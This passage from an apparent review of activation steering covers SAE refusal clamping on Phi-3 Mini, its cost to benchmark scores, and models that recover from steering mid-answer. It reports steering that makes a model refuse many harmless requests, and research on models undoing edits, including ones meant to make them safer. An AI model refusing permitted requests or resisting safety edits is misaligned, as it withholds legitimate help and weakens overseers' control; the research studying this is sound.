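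Ordinary vectors seem to lie in between. Buurmeijer's pushes changed the predicted movement gradually and mostly in the expected order. But when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strongly amplified the AI-disclaimer feature in Qwen3-1.7B, the model produced text about deep contemplation, which no one would have expected from the feature's label. In Fan's data, results mostly went from no effect to success to incoherence as steering got stronger. But the labels used to classify the outputs had no separate category for a coherent answer about something else, so a change of the kind Hewitt describes could have gone unnoticed.

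Models can also represent robot variables as curves. In MolmoAct2, a BSF feature for the robot's own state forms three looping branches that meet in a common stem, with the state values in order along the curves. As with the helix, a straight push soon leaves the curve. This problem is milder than Hewitt's result, because a single block can still represent such a shape.

An engineer can treat a direction as linear only over the range of strengths already tested. Two edits that work well separately still need to be tested together.

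### The cost to other abilities

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) showed in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* that steering can have significant drawbacks. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, Microsoft's small language model, to refuse more harmful requests. They looked at which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were active when it refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and picked the one that raised refusals most consistently. They then clamped this feature to 10 or 12.

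The table shows refusals on Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless requests that includes attempts to trick the model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
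| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model refuse more often but did not make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 52 percentage points without steering, 50 at a clamp of 10 and 28 at a clamp of 12. The system prompt, which told the model to consider safety before answering, also left the gap almost unchanged, but with no real loss of performance in knowledge or mathematics. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation had an average success rate of 29% with the system prompt and 33% with the clamp of 12.

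The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals do not explain its lower test scores. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities. Clamping could also be harmful in itself, because it holds the feature at 10 on every token of an arithmetic problem, where the feature would normally be at or near zero. The edit is at layer 6, so all the later layers have to process the result.

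Newer methods have not removed the problem. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, A-PSR expressed concepts more strongly than prompts did, but only by doing more damage elsewhere. In *Look Before You Steer*, a filter discarded about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 because they were too short, repetitive or incoherent. The refusal scores exclude these outputs, so a feature can count as easy to steer even if many of its outputs were unusable.

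Robotics has no established equivalent of MMLU for measuring how an edit affects a robot's other behaviour. The closest evidence is Jin's finding that suppressing a feature chosen for one task hurt an unrelated task about as much as the chosen one. A robot that performs its steered task well may therefore have become worse at tasks nobody tested.

The most promising remedy is to steer only when necessary. O'Brien's team cites earlier work that proposed conditional steering for this reason, and Buurmeijer's controller adds nothing while its reading is within the target range. A refusal edit that switched on only for suspicious requests would not affect how the model answers a mathematics problem. It would still need a reliable way to recognise suspicious requests, and clamping did not improve that ability.

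### Models that recover while the steering continues

Some models correct themselves partway through a steered answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain ordinary things while amplifying an unrelated SAE feature on every token. In one case, the team asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The second attempt was mostly about probability, apart from a stray reference to Snell's law in optics.

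A judge model divided each answer into attempts and scored them. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved its score in 3.8%, so about half its restarts helped. The four smaller models improved their scores in fewer than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. When Llama-3.3-70B was steered with vectors from contrasting Wikipedia texts, it improved at a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect isn't specific to SAE features.

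The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it would miss a model that drifted back to the topic without comment. The restart rate also depends on steering strength, which the team set separately for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Weaker steering leaves little to correct, and stronger steering produces gibberish.

#### Does the model detect the edit?

To begin correcting itself, the model has to detect that its answer is off-topic, and it seems to do this mostly from the text rather than by detecting interference in its activations. An unsteered model given the beginning of an off-topic answer corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, while the steered model did so in 2% to 3% in the same test. About 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones.

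It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself, because the steering continues. A few on-topic sentences may be enough to keep it there. The team tested this by giving the steered model an on-topic beginning of the same length. Its answers improved, but the text that followed when the model corrected itself improved 2.1 times as much. The preceding words therefore account for only about half of the recovery.

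The team also found 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers that didn't. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.006). Removing random features did not have this effect. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still happened without them.

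#### An instruction can work against an edit

When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the question if it noticed itself drifting, its rate of restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and its rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. The share of restarts that helped hardly changed, so the instruction made the model try more often without making it better at recovering. Training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also led to more attempts but no higher rate of success.

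An edit and a prompt act on the model at the same time and can push its behaviour in opposite directions. This matters when someone steers a model because instructions have failed, since the original instruction usually stays in place. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model's resistance to edits could protect it against malicious ones but could also undo an edit meant to make it safer.

The experiments tested only steering that was irrelevant to the question, which leaves an obvious error for the model to correct. An edit that makes an answer more cautious, or a grasp slightly deeper, leaves no such error. Resistance to these edits may be rarer, but it would also be harder to notice because the output would contain no explicit correction.
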